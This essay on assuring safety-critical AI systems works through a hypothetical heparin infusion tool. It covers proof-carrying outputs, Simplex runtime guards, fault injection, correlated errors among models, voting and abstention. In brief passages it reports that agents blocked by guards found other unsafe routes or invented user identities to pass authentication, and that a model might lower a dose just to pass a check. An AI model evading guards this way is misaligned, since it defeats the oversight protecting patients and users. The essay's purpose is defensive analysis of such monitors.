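In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Nobody has to trust the agents, because the proof checker's kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof. A proof on this scale suggests that labour will soon stop being the main obstacle to proving things about programs, although Fermat's theorem isn't itself about software.

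Someone still has to state the property to be proved, and a proof of the wrong property is useless. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant for centuries before anyone could prove it. Most software has no such statement to start from.

An assessor also needs to know what a proof assumes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* proposes certificates that list their assumptions by type, including any that rely on the judgement of a person or an AI model. The certificates cover the ordinary computations around a language model, but not the model itself.

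AI can write verification tools as well as proofs. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It isn't among the eight tools that gave wrong answers. But anyone who relies on its results has to trust the whole program, whereas a Lean proof mainly requires trust in the kernel and the statement of the theorem.

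### Certifying what the model produces

As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more practical to certify what a model produces instead of the model itself. Developers can have the model write a program or plan offline, certify the result, and leave the model out of the deployed system.

The pump controller that calculates a rate from three typed numbers is a good candidate. Engineers might begin with a safety rule for every input that the controller accepts:

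rate × concentration ≤ maximum dose × weight

The rate is in ml per hour, the concentration in mg per ml, the maximum dose in mg per kg per hour and the weight in kg. The model writes the program and a proof that it obeys the rule. If the program can break the rule, no valid proof exists, so the checker will reject any proof the model submits for it, and failed attempts won't endanger a patient, however many there are.

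The safety case then doesn't need the model's failure probability. It also doesn't matter whether the model is sensitive to wording or whether the supplier later replaces it, because the installed program stays the same. Engineers can trace the code to its requirements and test it at the boundaries, as they would if a person had written it.

Mistakes in the specification become the main danger. A program that always sets the rate to zero obeys the rule above, so the engineers need a second rule requiring the pump to deliver the ordered dose whenever that dose is within the limit. If one model drafts the specification, the program and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, which is a common-cause failure. People who understand the pump should write the specification, or at least review it line by line. Von Hippel and Miyazono contrast this approach, in which code is finished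 only when it provably meets a formal specification, with the growing habit of accepting AI-written code after minimal review.

The same approach works for a plan that people can check before using it, such as a week's operating theatre schedule. It doesn't work for reading free-text notes, because doctors write them while the system is in use. The model therefore has to run during treatment, and any check on its answer has to happen before the pump acts on it.

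## Guards that check outputs against fixed rules

If a guard checks each answer before the pump acts on it, the developer only has to show that dangerous rates almost never get past the guard, rather than that the model almost never proposes them. This is easier if the guard is a short conventional program, since it has to detect dangerous rates but not interpret the doctor's note.

F-16 fighter jets have carried such a guard since 2014. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The guard calculated that a crash was imminent, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

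The guard's calculation is about the aircraft and the ground, so it works the same way whoever or whatever is flying. Its designers therefore didn't have to verify the pilot's brain, which nobody can do, just as nobody can verify a language model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guard gets no harder to verify as the controller it protects becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the controller. They still want some confidence in the controller, and see the guard as an addition to that.

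### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to assure a system that contains AI. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. From the dependability perspective, they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components they can assure. In the pure forms of these approaches, the safety case relies either fully on the AI's good behaviour or not at all. Most real systems fall between the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on designs near the dependability end. Engineers used similar methods years ago for bought-in software whose origins they couldn't check.

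Many of the "guardrails" that come with language models belong to the trustworthiness perspective, because developers train them into the model or write them into its prompt. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these restrictions depend on the same reading of the situation as the answer they are supposed to check. If the model takes "hold heparin" to mean "keep it running", a prompt that forbids it to ignore an order to stop won't help, because the model doesn't recognize that it was given one. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) add in *Assured Autonomy* that prompts are not enforceable constraints. They write that once there is an external checker, the model only makes proposals, and a separate set of rules has to govern what happens to them.

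### The Simplex design

The best-known design for a guarded controller is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper (Crenshaw 2008). A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, with a simple, verified safety controller as a backup. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup if the complex controller is about to cause harm.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. If the car is *d* metres away and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

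*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

With 50 metres left to stop and braking of 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 28 m/s, or 102 km/h. If a car is doing 120 km/h at that distance, no backup can stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to do this. The module checks whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the backup then took over. If so, the complex controller may continue.

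Drug doses have the same problem. Ten consecutive hourly doses may each be below the hourly limit and still add up to an overdose, so a guard for the infusion tool should also limit the total dose over a longer period.

Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it for physical systems that use language models and similar AI. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that, in their version of Simplex, checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

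All of this depends on the guard running correctly. The original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, so if the complex controller, safety controller and decision module share a computer, one crash can disable all three. The *S3A* design avoids this by putting the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

### One request through the guard

Suppose a 70 kg adult is receiving heparin from a bag containing 100 units per ml, and the hospital limits the dose to 25 units per kg per hour (an invented figure). The tool reads the note that says to continue the heparin, and the model proposes 12 ml/h.

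The guard first parses the model's output into separate values for the drug, the rate and the unit. Von Hippel and Miyazono point out that a parser for a language model's output must be written without assumptions about the text it will receive. If the text doesn't have the right form, the guard rejects it with a clear error message, which the software can send back to the model for another try.

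Next, the guard checks that heparin is on the approved list, that the rate is a number and that the unit is ml/h. It then looks up the patient's weight in the hospital's records and the concentration in the pump's settings, and calculates the dose:

12 ml/h × 100 units/ml ÷ 70 kg = 17.1 units per kg per hour

This is below the limit, so the guard accepts the rate. For a child weighing 20 kg, the same 12 ml/h would be 60 units per kg per hour, and the guard would reject it. The guard must not take the weight and concentration from the model's output, because if the model misread the weight, the guard would use the same wrong value.

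When a proposal exceeds a dose limit, the guard should send the note to a clinician instead of prompting the model again. A model that has misread the order may just lower the dose until it passes the check.

The table shows what this guard does with several mistakes.

| Model's mistake | Proposed rate | Guard's response |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a sentence of explanation to the rate field | none | Rejects |
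| Gives the dose in units per hour as if it were ml/h | 1,200 ml/h | Rejects |
| Misplaces the decimal point | 120 ml/h | Rejects |
| Proposes a third too much | 16 ml/h | Accepts |
| Uses the rate meant for the patient in the next bed | 14 ml/h | Accepts |
| Reads an order to stop as an order to continue | 12 ml/h | Accepts |
| Reads an order to continue as an order to stop | 0 ml/h | Accepts |

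The guard catches rates that would be wrong for any patient of that weight, but not a rate that is wrong only because the doctor meant a different rate or a different patient.

Existing infusion pumps have the same limitation. They rely on the user to make sure the drug goes to the right patient, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a 2026 expert panel report. Language models can't reliably notice such a mix-up either. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment in which six models made 1.2 million calls to health-record tools and often failed to detect mismatched patient identities.

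A hospital can partly address this by adding a rule. If a nurse scans the patient's wristband, the guard can compare that identity with the one attached to the note. This would catch a note sent to the wrong pump, but not an order that a doctor typed into the wrong patient's record.

Dividing the model's output into separate facts gives the guard more to check, as an output schema does. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC, which uses a language model to extract components such as the dosage and frequency, then assembles them into complete directions.

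### Multiplying two failure probabilities

The system fails dangerously only if the model makes a dangerous proposal and the guard lets it through:

P(system fails) = P(model fails) × P(guard misses, given that the model has failed)

If each probability on the right is 10⁻³, their product is 10⁻⁶, the infusion tool's target. The hospital could then use a model that fails once in a thousand requests, and would need only about 3,000 failure-free cases to support that failure rate with 95% confidence.

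The guard's figure is much harder to confirm if the hospital waits for real failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the hospital needs to see the guard stop about 3,000 dangerous proposals without missing any. The model makes one dangerous proposal in every thousand requests, so collecting that many takes about three million requests, as many as the hospital would need to test the tool without a guard.

Dividing the target differently between the model and the guard doesn't reduce the number of requests needed for testing. If the target failure probability is *T* and the model's is *p*, the guard may miss at most a share *T*/*p* of the model's failures. Confirming that takes 3*p*/*T* failures. The model fails about once every 1/*p* requests, so producing that many failures takes about 3/*T* requests, whatever *p* is. For example, confirming that a guard stops 99 of every 100 failures takes only 300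 failures, but a model that fails once in 10,000 requests needs about three million requests to produce them.

The words "given that the model has failed" also matter. Suppose one note in a hundred is confusing in some way. On those notes, the model fails 10% of the time and the guard would miss 10% of dangerous proposals, while on all other notes neither goes wrong. Averaged over all notes, each has a failure probability of 10⁻³, but the system fails with probability

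0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

This is a hundred times the product of the two averages. A premature baby could be such a case if the notes are unlike those the model usually receives and the recorded weight is out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying two failure rates simplistic, because there is no feasible way to confirm that two components fail independently and no strong reason to believe that they do.

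They think much stronger claims are possible for a guard so simple and well checked that it may have no faults. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure that a guard is free of faults, and assumes that a faulty guard would miss everything. If the model fails once in a thousand requests, the assessor's probability of a system failure on the next request is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The assessor has to assume that doubts about the guard's code are unrelated to how often the model fails, but doesn't have to assume anything about which notes are hard for both components. However, one in a million is an average over the case where the guard has no faults and the case where it is faulty, and in the faulty case the hospital could face 2,000 dangerous failures a year.

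The argument also covers only the dangers that the guard's rules describe. If 90% of the model's dangerous proposals break a dose limit, a perfect guard stops all of those, but the other 10% still reach the pump. If the model fails once in 1,000 requests, the system then fails once in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target rate. To meet the target, the rules would have to cover 99.9% of the dangerous proposals.

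### Checking the guard by analysis and injected faults

A guard is useful for certification because engineers can gather evidence about it without waiting for the model to fail. The infusion guard has few enough possible inputs to test them all. If it accepts 40 drugs (each in one standard concentration), 1,981 weights and 301 rates from 0 to 30 ml/h, there are about 24 million combinations. A computer can run all of them in minutes and compare the results with those of a second program that somebody else wrote from the same rules. Engineers could also prove that the code follows the rules.

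This shows that the guard applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are adequate. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of fixed rules for AI agents, stresses that a guard can always give the same verdict for the same input and still have an incomplete policy. It recommends scenarios written by independent people, tests that cover every rule, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, engineers deliberately introduce an error into a rule, for instance by changing "above" to "below", and check whether their tests detect it.

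Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to test whether the protection against them works. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, used it on real infusion pumps in the newborn intensive care unit of Helsinki University Hospital. They set each drug's upper dose limit 10% above its highest usual dose, then programmed the pumps with errors based partly on the unit's own incident reports, for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg.

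| Injected error | Cases that triggered an alert |
|---|---|
| Ten times the right rate | 32 of 32 |
| Five times the right rate | 26 of 32 |
| Twice the right rate | 12 of 32 |
| Another drug's rate | 24 of 98 |

The pumps raised no alerts for the 32 correct doses, but they missed errors that started from a low dose. For example, fentanyl, a strong painkiller, had a usual range of 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kg per hour and a limit of 2.2. Doubling the lowest dose gives 1 microgram per kg per hour, which is below the limit and an ordinary dose for another baby.

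For every drug in the study, a tenfold error on a usual dose must trigger an alert. The limit is 1.1 times the highest usual dose, so ten times even the lowest usual dose exceeds it if the highest is less than about nine times the lowest, which was true of every drug in the study. This calculation is stronger evidence than the 32 tests, which alone could not rule out a miss rate of about 9%.

How well such a guard protects the infusion tool depends on which mistakes the model makes. If all its dangerous proposals were tenfold errors, these limits would stop every one. If half were tenfold errors and half were drug mix-ups, about 38% would get through at the rates in the table, and the guard would make the system less than three times safer. The Helsinki pumps had only upper limits, which staff could override. Kuitunen and colleagues say a good system also needs lower limits and limits that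 nobody can override. Lower limits would probably catch some of the mix-ups.

The weak point of fault injection is therefore the choice of faults. If a tester injects only misplaced decimal points, a guard that never stops a misreading of "hold" will still get an excellent score. The hospital could also test the guard on failures from altered models like those of Angell and colleagues, although an altered model might not make the same mistakes as the real one.

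The mix of mistakes can also change when the supplier updates the model. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* links the remaining risk under rule-based supervision to both the model and how the hospital uses it. After an update, the hospital would have to measure the miss rate again because it may have changed, though a proof that no rate above the limit can reach the pump would still hold.

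### Rules for AI agents

Guards use a general technique called runtime verification, which means checking what a system does against a specification while it runs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes three layers of it for language models. The first looks for forbidden words or patterns in the output, the second enforces rules about a particular field, and the third tries to predict violations. When a check fails, the system may ask the model to try again or decline to answer.

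Writing the rules takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model write them. One system, AgentSpec, uses rules that specify when to check, what to check and what to do about a violation. *NOMOS* (2026) cites AgentSpec's results for rules that a model generated for robots and similar agents, which had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. The rules were usually right when they flagged something but missed about 29% of what they should have flagged. Those misses would matter most in a safety-critical system, so people still have to review the rules.

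*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checks could intercept forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that some agents found another unsafe route after the guard blocked the direct one, or made up user identities to get past authentication checks. A guard should therefore take identities from a trusted source, just as the infusion guard takes the patient's weight from the hospital's records.

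*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that guards can also help agents finish their tasks. The software in its tests let agents take actions that broke the rules, and these actions could silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to complete. Blocking such actions kept the records intact and improved both safety and task success. In November, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar guards on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect. This may be because guards make little difference when an agent seldom breaks the rules they cover. A developer can't assume that guards will help one agent because they helped another.

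Most of these guards check one action at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that they guarantee safety for at most the next few steps, and that no current system reliably connects the safety of each action with the safety of the whole task. For example, an agent might make two permitted changes to a patient's record that are harmful only in combination.

### False alarms and people who bypass the guard

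Stricter rules catch more dangerous outputs but also block more good ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checked recorded agent runs against formal rules about sequences of actions. Its generic rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). At that rate, the infusion tool would send clinicians about 586,000 false alarms a year.

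Even a much better guard can produce mostly false alarms. If the model fails once in a thousand requests, it makes 2,000 dangerous proposals a year. A guard that catches them all but wrongly rejects 1% of safe proposals raises about 22,000 alarms, with ten false alarms for every real one. Staff may then start to dismiss alarms without looking at them.

A guard can't stop outputs that bypass it, and hospitals already have this problem with infusion pumps. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana et al., 2026) reports that staff at a hospital in Bogotá ran 34% of 35,738 infusions in a basic mode, in which the pump isn't set to a specific drug and so can't apply that drug's limits. If a model made one dangerous proposal per thousand requests and 34% of those proposals bypassed an otherwise perfect guard, it would still cause about 340 dangerous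 failures per million requests.

The pumps also recorded 9,995 occasions when staff overrode a soft limit, which only gives a warning, and 5,589 when a hard limit blocked them. Some blocked entries were far outside the permitted range, such as 200 mg per hour of the sedative midazolam when the maximum was 15. Hard limits stop some gross errors, but the records don't show how many of the blocked doses would have harmed a patient.

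The infusion tool would be safest if its proposals could reach the pump only through the guard. Making all the limits hard would add protection, but a hard limit set for ordinary patients could deny an intensive care patient a life-saving dose. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits because these patients sometimes need more than the usual maximum. The hospital could instead set a soft limit near the usual maximum and a hard one well above it, and require a doctor to approve any dose in between.

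### No safe state, or no time to reach it

A guard needs something safe to do when it rejects an output. A car can stop, but since an aeroplane can't, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup can fly it in a circle through clear air, and that a spacecraft's backup can move it into a safe orbit. Both take planning, because the system must always be able to reach the safe state from where it is.

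For an infusion, the safe state depends on the drug and the patient. Stopping the pump may be harmless with one drug, but it can quickly be fatal with noradrenaline, which maintains blood pressure in critically ill patients. The guard could leave the pump at its current rate and call a clinician. But for the patient with bleeding gums, the current rate of heparin is dangerous, and the danger grows with each minute the clinician takes to respond. The hospital therefore needs a time limit for responding and a plan for what happens if nobody does.

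Checking fixed rules takes very little time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* puts it at milliseconds per rule, which makes no practical difference to an infusion. A guard that also waits for a language model is slower, and Ferrando warns that this may take too long for driving or medical robots. If the car in the earlier example takes *t* seconds to start braking, the condition for stopping in time becomes

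*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

At 50 metres from the wall, a delay of one second reduces the highest safe speed from 102 km/h to about 77.

### Guards that have to interpret the world

Fixed rules work best when the guard can measure what it needs with ordinary instruments. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back.

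A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because a rule against hitting pedestrians is useless unless the guard can recognise a pedestrian. If the guard relies on the car's own AI to do this, it will share the AI's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on those classifications could not have predicted the collision.

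One answer is to give the guard its own sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, and notes that identical copies of a component share its design faults, while different methods and sensors make shared failures less likely. But a guard that uses no AI perceives much less, and may brake hard for a cardboard box. Braking also doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

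One proposal is to arrange protection in layers, as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the reactor, a second system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, highly assured third system shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the second layer could use AI to change lanes before an obstacle is close enough to trigger the emergency brake. The safety claim would still depend on the brake, and the AI layer would only have to keep emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate.

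Some dangers don't appear in any rule because nobody has thought of them. Developers can add a rule after each incident, but how much this helps depends on how many faults there are. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman to compare two systems that each fail once in a million demands. One has 100 serious faults that each occur once in 100 million demands, and the other has 100,000 that each occur once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, which the infusion tool would take 500 years to handle, developers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second.

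Sometimes the job can be changed so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic. A full input form would make the model unnecessary, but the hospital could require doctors to tick "stop" or "continue" beside their free-text note. If the doctor ticked "stop" for the patient with bleeding gums, the guard could reject 12 ml/h without interpreting the note. This would work only for the choices that the hospital had turned into boxes, and doctors sometimes tick the wrong one. A person or another language model would have to read the note to check anything else in it.

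## Second models, stated confidence and human reviewers

A dose limit can't catch the mistake when the tool proposes 12 ml/h in response to the note to stop the infusion. A second language model or a nurse might catch it, or the first model might show that it is unsure, but any of these checks can fail on the same note.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the errors that a model actually makes, because a checker with high overall accuracy can still accept a large share of them. If one in a thousand of the model's proposals is dangerous, a checker that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but accepts every dangerous proposal.

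### Taking a vote

Suppose three models read each note and the software follows the majority. If each model errs on a share *p* of notes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two err on the same note is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of one model's error rate. If all three models share a tenth of their errors, those shared errors alone produce a wrong majority on 0.1% of notes, and the total rises to about 0.12%.

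| Each model errs | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 1 million |

If the models share a tenth of their errors, voting can make the system at most ten times safer than a single model, however good the models are. To meet the infusion tool's target of one dangerous failure in a million requests, each model could fail dangerously at most once in 100,000.

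In the table, any two errors count as a wrong majority. But two wrong models may give different rates, and the software can call a clinician when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. This protects against every error except one that both programs make.

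### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the results are put to a vote. To find out whether such programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write a program that decided from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. All the students worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

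The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested heavily. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. There were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' mathematics for these mistakes, not the specification. Programs from both universities shared faults.

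Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that small differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to prevent shared failures.

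In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

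Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times per million tests, and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times per million tests and the worst group failed 419 times, so voting protects well against accidentally choosing a very bad program. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than half a failure per million tests.

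### Why testing can't establish independence

Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers who calculated the million-year flight test, explain why testing can't show that two programs, or two models, fail independently enough to meet a strict target. A system that votes among three programs fails at least as often as any two of them fail together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, the developer has to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as checking the whole system's failure rate directly.

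Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A developer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can reveal shared failures, but they can't rule them out in very reliable programs.

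Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to justify modest confidence that models fail independently, and to detect signs that they don't. For the infusion tool, modest confidence isn't enough to justify multiplying the models' failure rates, so the hospital would have to test the three models and the voting software as one system, with as many cases as a single model needs.

### How often language models share errors

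Language models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, whichever company made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

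In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The paper estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of models, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.39, the panel's nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the items.

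Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and none of the 67 solved 17 of them, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. No vote can help on such problems, since there is no right answer to choose. (A mistake in the answer key would look the same, and 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.)

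A developer might try to reduce shared errors by taking the checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept the same false claim with probability

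*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' activations, and found a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Two models from different families both accepted a false claim only slightly less often than two from the same family (8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8%). The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

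That conclusion may not hold for models that rarely err. The models in the study made many mistakes, so about half of the overlap would have occurred by chance. If two models each err once in a thousand cases, chance overlap almost disappears, and the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is very close to the correlation *ρ*. A second model would then miss about 26% of the first one's errors at a correlation of 0.26, and about 36% at 0.36. Choosing a model from a different family would therefore be worthwhile for the infusion tool, though a checker that catches three in four errors makes the system only about four times safer.

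Some measurements are more encouraging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check long reports and coding sessions against specific requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. The best models scored 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding, about the same as people. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of automated judge made mistakes in the same places as language models. The overlap evidently depends on the task, so the hospital would have to measure it on infusion notes.

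### Giving the checker a different job

Asking a model to check its own answers is the easiest option, but it can work poorly. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a new session. They accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

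Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. Their method finds a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, has the model look for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decides between them. The share of wrong answers it accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the answer. Larger models may check their own work better, especially on text.

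For the stop note, the equivalent would be to ask "Does the note give a reason to stop heparin?" instead of "Is 12 ml/h correct?" A model that misinterprets "hold" may still identify bleeding gums as a reason to stop.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that a checker is most useful when it reads evidence that the first model didn't use. It gives the example of two models that agree because both relied on the same outdated source. A second model in the hospital could read the patient's blood results and drug chart, and flag an order to continue heparin in a patient whose blood is already clotting too slowly. This check would help even if the second model misread notes in the same ways as the first.

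The hospital can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The infusion tool's checkers could separately judge "the doctor wants the heparin to continue" and "the doctor wants the heparin to stop". But if both models accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, the test misses the error. Depending on the data, the test found between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their written answers.

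### Letting the model decline

A model can also leave difficult notes to a clinician. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this approach, selective prediction, as answering some cases and abstaining on the rest. The software gives each answer a confidence score and uses only those that score above a threshold. The relevant measure is then the error rate among the answers it uses.

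Suppose the infusion tool fails dangerously on one note in 1,000, and half of those failures are among the 5% of notes with the lowest confidence. If clinicians take over that 5%, the failure rate on the remaining notes falls to about one in 1,900. This is an improvement for a modest amount of work, but the rate is still more than 500 times the target. To meet the target, the tool would have to abstain on about 999 of every 1,000 notes it would otherwise get dangerously wrong. The agents whose confidence ratings hardly separated successes from failures fell far short of that.

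Models differ greatly in how willing they are to abstain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can say it doesn't know. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calls the share it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, the "hallucination rate". *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

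These percentages are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 90% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 6.2% | 14.2% |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong, because it recalls fewer facts. The last row matters most for a safety case. AA-Omniscience also differs from the infusion tool's task, because it tests recall of facts rather than interpretation of a supplied note. A model that readily declines to answer when it can't recall a date might still interpret "hold" as "keep running" with high confidence.

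### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold. It produces a set of possible answers and guarantees, for any model, how often the set contains the right one.

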